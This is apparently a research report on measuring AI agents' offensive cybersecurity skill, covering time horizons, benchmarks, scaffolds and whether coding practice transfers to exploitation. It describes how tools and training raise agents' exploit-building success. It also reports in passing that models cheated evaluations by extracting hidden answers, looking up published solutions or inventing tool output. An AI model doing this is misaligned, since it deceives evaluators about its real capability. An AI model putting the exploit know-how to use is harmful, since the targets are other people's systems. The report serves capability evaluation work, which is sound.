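In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, which is a little under threefold growth per year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends, and AISI couldn't say whether this was a one-off jump or a faster trend.

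| Source | Tasks | Success rate | Human times | Limit per task | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software, machine learning, some security | 50% and 80% | Mostly timed professionals | Enough for scores to level off | 4.2 months since late 2024 (AISI's calculation, at 80%) |
| Peters, 2025 | Terminal commands, capture-the-flag | 50% | Mostly estimated with a model's help | 15 or 25 tool calls on capture-the-flag tasks | About 5 months |
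| Lyptus, 2026 | The same kinds, plus real vulnerabilities | 50% | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, 2026 | Self-contained security tasks | 80% | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months since late 2024, then exceeded |

### One model on two scales

METR and Lyptus both report results for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for software is about 12 hours, nearly four times Lyptus's 3.2 hours for security. On the face of it, the model was much better at software than at security in early 2026.

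Much of that difference may come from the token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens instead of two million. METR says it gives models enough computation for their scores to stop rising. If Opus 4.6 gained as much from the larger budget as GPT-5.3 Codex did, its security horizon would be about 11 hours, and the gap would almost disappear.

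That projection applies one model's gain to another, so it shows only that the result is plausible. It also does not settle whether ten million tokens were enough. AISI's evaluators used up to 100 million tokens on simulated networks and thought that even more would help, which is consistent with the institute's separate study of token budgets by McFadyen and colleagues. With an unlimited budget, the security horizon might even be longer than the software horizon.

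Differences in how researchers obtained human times could shift the comparison in either direction. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An ordinary average would be about 25% higher. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* notes that the human baselines in Cybench and a similar collection are based on first-solve times and team scores from competitions. A first-solve time makes a task look short because it belongs to the fastest of many teams, but it can also make the task look long if the clock was running while that team worked on other problems.

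Under the formula, if one group's human times are all half as long as another's, its horizon for every model is also half as long, but the doubling time stays the same. Growth rates are therefore easier to compare across fields than horizons. This holds only if the proportional error is the same for short and long tasks, and real timings are scarcest for long tasks.

Confusing the 80% and 50% success rates can distort the comparison more than either of these. In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 80 minutes with the average slope of METR's suite, or nearly three hours with Opus 4.5's flatter slope. Someone who compared the 16 minutes with METR's headline figures, which are for 50% success, would conclude that security lagged far behind software, when much of the gap came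 from the choice of threshold.

### Suites that run out, and tasks that overlap

A suite can't measure horizons much longer than its longest tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, despite the token cap. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. At that point, neither series could show which field was ahead.

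Harder tests have restored some separation between models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved its newest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. In software, METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing that update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. He takes the figures from another news outlet, so they deserve some caution.

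Having too few tasks of middling length in a suite can also distort the results. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on METR's original tasks, notes that only 14 of them took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which lowered the fitted curve.

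There were only six such tasks, most of them capture-the-flag exercises. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking. If so, the model's weakness in security lowered a score that most readers took as a measure of software skill. Conversely, a developer could raise a model's METR horizon by training it on security contests, without making it any better at ordinary programming.

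METR describes its tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its horizon is not independent of the security horizons. The agreement between its doubling time of 4.2 months and AISI's 4.7 is partly due to this shared content. Refitting METR's curve without the security tasks would show how much, and METR publishes the raw data needed to do this. But the refit would have even fewer long tasks to draw on, so its result would have wide error bars.

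The essay goes further and claims that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the shape of the curve. A METR employee replied that a quick refit with a different curve also produced exponential growth. He thinks the trend arises because the tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of human time and models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate. Another commenter, who assumed no particular curve, got a similar trend with wider error bars. So the growth seems real, but a doubling of the horizon may correspond to only a few more solved tasks.

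Cheating adds another uncertainty. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Peters caught models looking up published solutions to his security tasks several times, until he restricted their network access. Such attempts complicate comparisons between software and security because breaking into the test environment is itself a security skill. A model that is good at it could appear better at software than it is.

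### Whether the same models lead

Comparing models by rank avoids human times altogether. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the same logistic function as the time horizon:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The fit estimates all three from the scores, without needing human completion times. Suppose one model scores 90% on benchmark A and 50% on benchmark B, and α is 1 for both. Then C − D is 2.2 on A and zero on B, so B is 2.2 units harder. A second model tested only on B can then be placed on the same scale as a third tested only on A. The absolute values of C and D are arbitrary, since adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the predicted scores.

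Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) based a cyber version of the index on about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test whether a model can build an exploit, and only one is specifically about defence. Epoch AI adjusted some scores to account for tasks that nobody could solve. On ExploitGym, it assumed that only 65% of the vulnerabilities allow the required kind of attack, which raises Mythos Preview's score from 17% to 27%.

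The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview clearly better at building exploits. However, the intervals overlap, and several of the benchmarks first used to compare the models were nearly saturated. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which explains some of the public disagreement about how special the model was.

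Mythos Preview seems to have stood out on the general index too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi discusses METR's report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. He grants that the scores of public models alone could suggest that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept its earlier pace. He rejects that reading because, with Anthropic's unreleased models included, the progress looks like a general acceleration. On either reading, the model that leapt ahead in security was also strong in general, which suggests that its lead was not peculiar to security.

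The ranking of models is less consistent across individual tests. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, but Mythos completed a simulated corporate attack in three runs out of ten, compared with two for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.3 Codex, which shared first place in the Lyptus results, did well on separate security tasks but completed none of the multi-step scenarios in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*.

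Safety filters can change the ranking as well. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in 11 fields that include software, biology, finance and cybersecurity. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 12% of tasks, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. But filters held back Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra comes first. Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributes to its looser filters.

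### How far open-weight models lag

Comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed models is another way to test whether skill in security simply follows general ability. If it does, open-weight models should trail by about as many months in security as in software engineering and science. A longer lag would suggest that the leading developers had put extra work into security.

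In security, estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones agree fairly well. Lyptus found that the open model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If horizons double every 4.7 months, an open model that is four to seven months behind has a horizon between a little over half and about a third of the leader's.

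The size of the lag depends on the task. On AISI's self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got no further because it lacked security skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan, a weakness that wouldn't be specific to security. AISI treats the simulated network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than self-contained tasks.

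For general ability, it is harder to find a lag in months from the same kind of test, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. GDPx covers many fields, and on it DeepSeek 4.1 Flash scored 5.4% and GLM 5.3 scored 2.7%, against a top score of 12%. Converting these gaps into months requires knowing when closed models passed the same scores, and GDPx has no such history because it was first released in November 2026. The prediction of equal lags is a good one, but it can't yet be checked with these figures.

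### Two lines that both rise

A plot of models' security horizons against their software horizons would show a close relationship. This would be true even if neither skill affected the other, because newer models score higher on both.

Two upward trends can produce a strong correlation on their own. Suppose models are released at an even pace over two years, with software horizons doubling every 4.2 months and security horizons every 4.7. Suppose also that each horizon departs from its trend at random, typically by half a doubling, and that the departures in the two fields are unrelated. The correlation between the logarithms of the two horizons is then about 0.9. Over a longer period it would be even closer to 1, because the trends keep growing while the random departures don't.

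Similar doubling times don't show transfer either. Peters thought both curves probably had the same causes, including larger models, better training methods and more computation during each task.

A better test removes the trend from each series and compares what is left. If models that are unusually good at software for their release date also tend to be unusually good at security, then something other than release date connects the two. Mythos Preview fits this pattern to some degree. It far exceeded AISI's trend in security, and when AISI included it in METR's software series, the doubling time fell slightly, from 4.2 to 4.0 months. But its software horizon was at the edge of what METR could measure, so it is uncertain how far the model departed from the software trend.

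One model is also weak evidence. AISI fits its trends only to the most capable model at any given time, so each trend rests on a handful of points, and the measurement error on each point can be as large as the departure from the trend. Even with dozens of models, a consistent pattern would show only that the same models lead across fields, not that training in one field improves performance in another.

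## Fitting software agents with security tools

Researchers cannot easily remove programming from a model's training to test whether it gets worse at hacking. Changing the scaffold is much easier, because a scaffold is an ordinary program. In *EnIGMA*, Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) adapted SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, for capture-the-flag challenges. Several of them had also worked on SWE-agent.

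*SWE-agent* (2024) introduced the agent-computer interface, a set of commands that suits a language model the way windows and buttons suit people. According to *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026), careful design of these commands made agents significantly better at navigating a project, editing its code and running its tests. These skills cover most of what a SWE-bench task requires, but not some things that capture-the-flag players do all the time.

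### Programs that wait for an answer

SWE-agent was built around a shell, a program that reads a typed command, runs it, prints the result and waits for the next one. This works well for commands that finish by themselves, such as a file search or a test run.

A debugger, which lets a person watch a program as it runs, has its own cycle of commands and responses. The user pauses the program at some point, inspects the memory, moves forward one step and inspects it again. A connection to a server can work the same way, with the server sending a prompt and waiting for the reply. SWE-agent's documentation for the new tools, *Interactive Agent Tools (IATs)*, explains that agents built around one shell could neither open a second cycle inside the first nor start one beside it. The command that starts a debugger doesn't finish until the debugger closes, so the model never got a turn to use it.

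EnIGMA keeps the debugger and the server connection open in separate sessions, so the main shell stays free for other commands. With the debugger, the model can start and stop the program, step through it and set breakpoints (points where it pauses). Another command passes any other instruction to gdb, the underlying debugger. The server tool has one command for connecting and one for sending a line of text or raw bytes.

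SWE-agent had lacked a way to run interactive programs such as debuggers, which is a more general gap than a lack of security knowledge. Programmers use debuggers too, and according to the documentation, the new tools work with all uses of SWE-agent.

### What the refitted agent scored

Abramovich and colleagues tested EnIGMA on 390 challenges from four benchmarks and reported the best results to date on three of them. An earlier version, Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues' *Enhanced Interactive Generative Model Agent for CTF Challenges* (2024), gives these scores for three of the benchmarks:

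| Scaffold and model | NYU CTF | InterCode-CTF | HackTheBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnIGMA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 67.0% | 26.0% |
| EnIGMA, GPT-4o | 9.0% | 69.0% | 16.0% |
| EnIGMA, GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0% | 72.0% | 18.0% |
| NYU CTF agent, GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0% | – | 20.0% |
| InterCode-CTF agent | – | 40.0% | – |
| Google DeepMind agent, Gemini Ultra | – | 24.0% | – |

The 2024 version claims that EnIGMA solved more than three times as many NYU CTF challenges as the previous best agent (13.5% compared with 4.0%), but the two agents used different models as well as different scaffolds. With GPT-4 Turbo in both scaffolds, EnIGMA scores 7.0%, which is 1.75 times the earlier agent's score and amounts to six more of the benchmark's 200 challenges. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside EnIGMA multiplies the score by another 1.9, so the model accounts for about half of the improvement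 in relative terms.

On HackTheBox, the older agent did slightly better when both scaffolds used GPT-4 Turbo. The scores are all even percentages, as they would be with 50 challenges, so the difference may be a single challenge.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the interactive tools, because the two scaffolds differ in other ways. A better test is to remove only those tools from EnIGMA. SWE-agent's documentation reports that the agent performed worse without them, which supports the claim that the tools helped.

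### Remembered flags and invented output

Abramovich and colleagues also examined two ways such scores can mislead. One is leakage: people publish solutions to old competitions, so a model may have read the flag during training. The automatic check accepts both a remembered flag and one the agent recovered by breaking in. The team developed new methods to estimate how much leakage occurred.

The other problem was named "soliloquizing", in which a model writes a command and then makes up the output instead of waiting for the real one. It then continues from the made-up output without having interacted with the target.

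An agent that invents a tool's output usually just wastes the attempt. But if the invented output contains the correct flag, the model almost certainly memorized it, because such a string is too hard to guess by chance. In software repair, an invented test result can't make a bad patch pass, because the evaluators run the tests themselves.

Later evaluators generated a new random flag for every run, as Wang and colleagues did in ExploitGym, so that a model couldn't submit a flag it remembered. A model can still benefit from already knowing how a published challenge works.

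### Chemistry agents

The first science agents also depended on added tools. In *ChemCrow* (2023), Bran and colleagues connected GPT-4 to 18 tools, using the same ReAct loop as software agents. Some tools searched the web and the scientific literature, while others covered the properties of molecules and reactions. The agent could also send syntheses to a robotic platform. The 14 trial tasks included synthesising a target molecule and finding molecules that act similarly.

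Boiko and colleagues built the agent in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023) from more general parts: a planner, a web searcher, a documentation searcher and a module for running code. The parts specific to chemistry were the documents and a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments on remote instructions. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) lists two coupling reactions and the synthesis of ibuprofen among the agent's experiments.

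The security tools were easier to replace than the chemistry tools. EnIGMA's debugger and server connection provided functions that software can perform, and a model that programs well enough can write a substitute for the server tool in a few lines of Python, but it can't gain access to a laboratory by writing code. This suggests that specialised scaffolds would become unnecessary sooner in security than in experimental science, and in security they largely have.

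### General scaffolds in 2026

By 2026, evaluators often tested agents without a security scaffold. Wang and colleagues ran each model in a recommended coding scaffold and provided no tools made for exploitation, which they list as a limitation. *CyberBinGym* (November 2026), a test in which agents attack compiled programs without the source code, also uses coding scaffolds. OpenAI's scaffold Codex, with GPT-5.6, produced working exploits on 20% of the tasks, even though compiled programs are where one would most expect an agent to need EnIGMA's debugger.

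A strong model can evidently build exploits in a general scaffold. Wang and colleagues ran four of the models they tested in the same one, Claude Code, and the totals ranged from four exploits for GLM-5.1 to 157 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, but that seems unlikely to explain its tenfold lead over Opus 4.6, the next best of the four.

These results can't show what a specialised scaffold would have added, because each model ran in only one scaffold. Scaffolds vary a great deal. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares coding agents' source code, reports that SWE-agent offers the model 35 tools and Aider offers none.

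### One model in several scaffolds

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, come closest to separating the two effects. They first ran three general coding scaffolds with GPT-5 on the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each containing a hidden flag. They then took the best scaffold, Codex, and changed the model inside it.

The comparison uses published scores for two systems designed for penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a computer system with its owner's permission. MAPTA divides the work among three roles, one of which validates the results. PentestGPT V2 has 38 tools, estimates a task's difficulty and searches a tree of possible attacks.

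| Model | Scaffold | One attempt (average) | Solved in either of two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Pi | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5 | OpenCode | 53.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 | MAPTA (security) | 76.9% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex | 79.8% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | PentestGPT V2 (security) | 85.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 92.3% | 95.2% |

With the same model, the two security systems scored 9.6 and 5.2 points higher than Codex. These are rough estimates of what specialisation adds, because Dhakal and colleagues didn't rerun either system and had to repair about 40 of the targets before using them. The two gaps come from different systems, so the smaller second gap doesn't show that specialisation is becoming less useful.

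MAPTA was also cheaper, at $21.38 for its run compared with $27.71 for one pass with Codex. A second pass raised Codex's score slightly above MAPTA's, but the two passes together cost about two and a half times as much as MAPTA's run.

The choice of general scaffold mattered more than specialisation. GPT-5's solve rate was about 14 points higher in Codex than in OpenCode and 17 points higher than in Pi. OpenCode and Pi were cheaper to run but stopped exploring earlier on many of the tasks they failed.

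Changing the model made the biggest difference. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in Codex added 25 points. The spending limit per task also rose from $0.75 to $5, but this can't explain most of the gain, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the tasks for at most $0.75 each, while GPT-5 solved only 81 in two passes combined. With the score at 92.3%, a specialised scaffold has little left to add on this benchmark.

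Dhakal and colleagues also gave Codex security instructions. GPT-5's average fell to 58.7% with one version and 61.5% with another, and both made the runs more expensive. Each version had only two passes, so some of the drop could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. Newer models probably need much less instruction than the agent that Fang and colleagues tried on practice websites in early 2024, which depended heavily on its detailed instructions and documents.

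### Why general scaffolds differ

The largest scaffold effect on a security test comes from NVIDIA. Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents*, describe a general framework for building agents and tested it on CyberGym. With GPT-5.5 and no network access, their agent solved 86.8% of the tasks and Codex solved 64.9%. (The best combinations of model and scaffold had managed about 20% when *CyberGym* came out in 2025.)

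The NVIDIA agent had a shell, a to-do list and no special knowledge of security. But it also had code written for this benchmark, which submitted each proof of concept, checked that it matched the described flaw and resubmitted it several times to weed out unreliable crashes. When Codex received a guide to the submission format, it reached 83.5%, which suggests a good part of the 22-point gap reflected whether the agents submitted their work correctly. However, Codex also had network access in that run and could have looked things up, so the comparison isn't clean.

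Furgale and colleagues found similar effects in software engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5.5's step-by-step reasoning turned off, their general agent scored 67.2%, against 59.2% for OpenCode and 60.8% for Pi. With reasoning at its highest setting, it scored 82.2%, against 78.6% for OpenCode and 78.2% for Pi. They think their scaffold partly substitutes for planning and checking that stronger reasoning models increasingly do themselves.

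OpenCode and NVIDIA's agent differ in when they let a run end. OpenCode stops whenever the model replies without using a tool, and 77% of its failed runs with GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench ended within ten steps. NVIDIA's agent can't finish until it has supplied evidence and a command for verifying the result, which is good practice in any field. *SoK* (2026), which reviews how well AI systems write secure code, similarly attributes Codex's lead on two benchmarks to file access, a shell and the ability to build whole projects, rather than to extra knowledge of security.

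If strong models now do more of this work themselves, the choice of scaffold should matter less for them. The findings of *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fit that expectation. The study gave nine models 353 tasks in finding and repairing vulnerabilities, and ran each model in two general scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent (a simpler relative of SWE-agent) and Terminus-2.

For the three models with the highest pass rates, Terminus-2 was ahead of Mini-SWE-agent by 0.9 to 1.4 points, or only three to five tasks. The best and worst combinations of model and scaffold were nearly 20 points apart. Mini-SWE-agent scored higher on partial credit, so it's hard to call either scaffold better. Both are general-purpose, and the study doesn't show whether a scaffold built for security would have helped.

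*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) argues for combining scaffolds instead of choosing one. With the same model throughout, the best single scaffold solved 15 of 33 Cybench challenges, four scaffolds solved 17 between them, and a system in which different scaffolds exchanged findings solved 19. That is 12 percentage points more than the best single scaffold, but using several scaffolds also means making several attempts. In the XBOW experiment, running Codex a second time with GPT-5 added almost 11 points. Combining scaffolds may still be better than repeating one, but testing this would require giving a single scaffold the same number of attempts.

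### Specialised planning on a network

A scaffold with its own planning system might be more useful in a long attack across many machines than on a single web application. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, tried PentestGPT V2 on network attacks that had defeated every general agent in their study. Given the same tools, instructions and budget, it also failed. It could survey the targets and test for vulnerabilities, but didn't search systematically for passwords and other information that would have led it further into the network.

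So the specialised planning didn't fix the general agents' main weakness. But Liu and colleagues tested PentestGPT V2 only on cases the other agents had failed, so it could have done better or worse than them on the rest. Finding out would require running both kinds of scaffold on the whole benchmark with the same model.

Agents in a general scaffold can still have security tools. Dhakal and colleagues ran their agents on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many such tools, and Liu and colleagues supplied a similar collection with short instructions. Even so, the agents in the network study relied mainly on Python and curl, a standard program for sending web requests. GPT-5.5 failed in one attempt to break into a vulnerable server using Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, but succeeded in another after writing its own exploit.

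## Whether training on code improves security skill

GPT-5.5's ability to write its own exploit with general-purpose tools must have come mostly from its training. A model first learns from text that includes code and a good deal of writing about security. In post-training, the developer has the model practise tasks and adjusts it based on the results. Coding models do much of this practice on software tasks, which may or may not improve their security skill.

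### What practice on software can teach

In a typical practice task, as in SWE-bench, the model submits a patch and tests check whether it works. The developer then updates the model in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate records of successful attempts, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts of its own, and each update makes the actions in the better attempts more likely.

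A simple version of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task. Attempt *i* earns a reward r_i of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. If r̄ is the average reward, the update gives the actions in that attempt the weight

A_i = r_i − r̄.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. The actions in each successful attempt then get a weight of +0.75 and become more likely, while those in each failed attempt get −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

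The weight applies to everything the model did in an attempt, including the searches and test runs that led to the patch. A model that practises on software therefore also learns to navigate unfamiliar code, run a program to see what it does, interpret error messages and try something else when an idea fails. Someone looking for a vulnerability needs all of these skills and often uses the same tools.

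But the tests reward behaviour that the programmers intended. Someone hunting for an unknown vulnerability must think of inputs that the programmers never considered, and someone writing an exploit must control what happens when the program fails. An ordinary test suite rewards neither activity. (A model that fools the tests instead of repairing the program has found behaviour that their authors didn't intend, but developers try to train that habit away.)

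Software practice may still help indirectly, because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes. Suppose a model succeeds at some kind of exploit once in 10,000 attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 0.6%, so it will almost never learn anything. If software practice raises the success rate to one in 50, that chance rises to about 73% (1 − 0.98^64). The model would still fail 98% of the time on a test, but the developer could train it to improve.

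### Models trained on software, then on security

Organisers of capture-the-flag competitions rarely maintain their vulnerable systems after the event, so it is hard to collect records of agents attacking them. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, simulated these records from 6,188 write-ups in which players explain how they solved a challenge. One copy of the language model DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant and saw only the challenge. Another copy, which was given the write-up and the flag, played the terminal. It made up plausible output for each command and could give small hints.

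The researchers kept only runs that ended with the correct flag and passed checks on format and plausibility. They excluded write-ups from the competitions that supplied their test challenges. The final dataset had 9,464 records for supervised fine-tuning, and none involved a real target.

They then tested several open models before and after this training, with one attempt at each of 323 challenges from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. Two of the models, both called SWE-agent-LM, had already been post-trained on software repair. In the table, 7B and 32B stand for 7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

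| Model | Earlier specialisation | Solved before security training | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | None | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| SWE-agent-LM 7B | Software repair | 0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B | None | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM 32B | Software repair | 12.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | None | 22.0% | 33.4% |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the skills needed for debugging and code completion do not transfer to security. Before security training, the software models did worse than general models of the same size. But the larger software model's deficit comes almost entirely from InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level challenges, where it solved 31 of 91 and the general model solved 62. On the two harder sets, these models differed by only one challenge out of 192 and two out of 40, because neither could solve many.

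The smaller software model often failed to follow instructions at all. The researchers suspect severe overfitting, meaning the model had adapted so closely to its software tasks that it could do little else.

The results after security training fit this explanation. Both software models caught up with the general ones, to within 0.1 points at 7B and 1.6 points at 32B. They would have stayed clearly behind if the software training had done lasting damage, and they should have come out ahead if repairing software had taught them useful habits. The software training therefore seems to have kept the models from using abilities they already had, and it added little that helped with these challenges.

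The comparison is also flawed because SWE-agent-LM was developed from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a variant specialised in code, while the general models are plain Qwen2.5-Instruct. Without scores for the Coder variant itself, it is unclear whether the loss came from the software-repair training or from the earlier specialisation.

Security training helped every model, and Qwen3 32B came within four percentage points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 37.2%. But the main comparison lacks a control model trained on the same number of software records, also produced by DeepSeek-V3 and in the same format. Some of the gain probably came from imitating a stronger agent's general behavior, such as giving one command at a time. That would also explain how the smaller software model went from zero to 46.2% on InterCode-CTF after brief training.

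Successful attempts are scarce in security, even when agents have real challenges to practise on. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the agents used to collect training records solved 168 challenges unaided and 217 with hints from write-ups. Repaired bugs are plentiful in software engineering, so this scarcity in security may explain part of the gap between the two fields in 2025.

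Comparing versions of a single model avoids the problem of different origins. *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that one model solved 19.68% of NYU CTF Bench, while two versions of it trained further on code solved 4.79% and 23.40%. Training on code can evidently raise or lower a security score, and the direction may depend on what else the developer includes in the training data.

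### A code model from Meta

Meta built Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model, to write code and reason about it. Before releasing it openly, Meta compared it with three other open models and reported the results in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). In the practical tests, each model had ten 15-minute attempts.

| Test | Code World Model | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick |
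|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on security | 63.6% | 69.0% | 61.4% | 70.5% |
| Cybench challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Average share of steps completed on ten Hack The Box machines | 41.0% | 53.7% | 41.9% | 54.2% |
| Exploits of compiled programs, of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Meta concludes that Code World Model's security skill is comparable to or below that of the models it was compared with, so releasing it would add little risk. Training on code may still have helped. Qwen3-Coder, one of the models in the comparison, is also a code model and has 480 billion parameters, although it uses only 35 billion at a time. Code World Model equalled it on Cybench and beat Llama 4 Maverick, possibly because of its code training. To find out, one would have to test Code World Model before and after that training.

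When the models tried to exploit compiled programs, they struggled to manage attacks with many steps, guessed instead of using debugging tools, and couldn't go beyond widely documented techniques. More practice at debugging ordinary software might correct the guessing, but it would be less likely to teach a model to invent an attack, which requires looking for unintended behaviour.

### Why small models may not settle the matter

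A real benefit from training is hard to detect when scores are low. Suppose training multiplies a model's odds of success by 1.5, and all challenges are equally hard. A model that solved nine of the 192 NYU challenges, as the general 32B model did, would then solve about 13, a difference that luck alone could easily produce. A model that solved 96 would then solve about 115, a difference that luck is much less likely to explain. Most models in the 2025 experiment scored low on two of the three benchmarks.

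SWE-agent-LM was also trained differently from the largest models. It learned by imitation on a narrow set of software tasks, while developers of the largest models use far more varied tasks and add reinforcement learning. Broader training should make a model less likely to forget how to follow instructions outside software. A larger model may also be better at applying a general lesson, such as checking what happens at the boundary of an array, in a new setting. The experiments on small models did not test this.

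The results from small models show that training on code does not always improve security skill and can reduce it. They are much weaker evidence about models that already solve most software tasks.

### What the developers say they trained

Public statements by the leading developers are the main evidence about the largest models. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes its models' earlier skill at finding and exploiting flaws as a byproduct of developing generally useful assistants. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, a small team worked specifically on the model's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities and to test simulated security infrastructure, and deliberately avoided advanced exploitation and malware.

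Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the usable Cybench challenges within ten attempts, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, from about seven months earlier. General training also improved during those months, so the scores don't show how much the security work contributed.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) similarly described the model as the first "we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex, while the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%.

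The results on those two tests point strongly to security training as the cause, but general improvements may also have contributed. The new model gained 13 points on Terminal-Bench and 26 points on OSWorld-Verified, which tests ordinary computer use. Better handling of a terminal would also help with capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI published no version of the model without the security training, so the effects of that training can't be separated from those of general improvement.

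In the same figures, GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI's coding counterpart to the general model GPT-5.2, scored 67.4% on capture-the-flag challenges, almost the same as the general model's 67.7%. This comparison is weaker because their software scores were also close, so the coding version had little extra skill that could have carried over to security.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that while training Opus 4.7 it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities (*Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*). The model still improved at programming, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi judged its security skill similar to that of Opus 4.6. On ExploitGym, it exploited fewer targets than its predecessor.

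Coding skill can therefore rise while security skill stays about the same or falls. Either better coding would have improved security skill and Anthropic's intervention cancelled the gain, or better coding would not have improved it. Anthropic's decision to try the intervention suggests it expected some of the improvement in coding to carry over to security.

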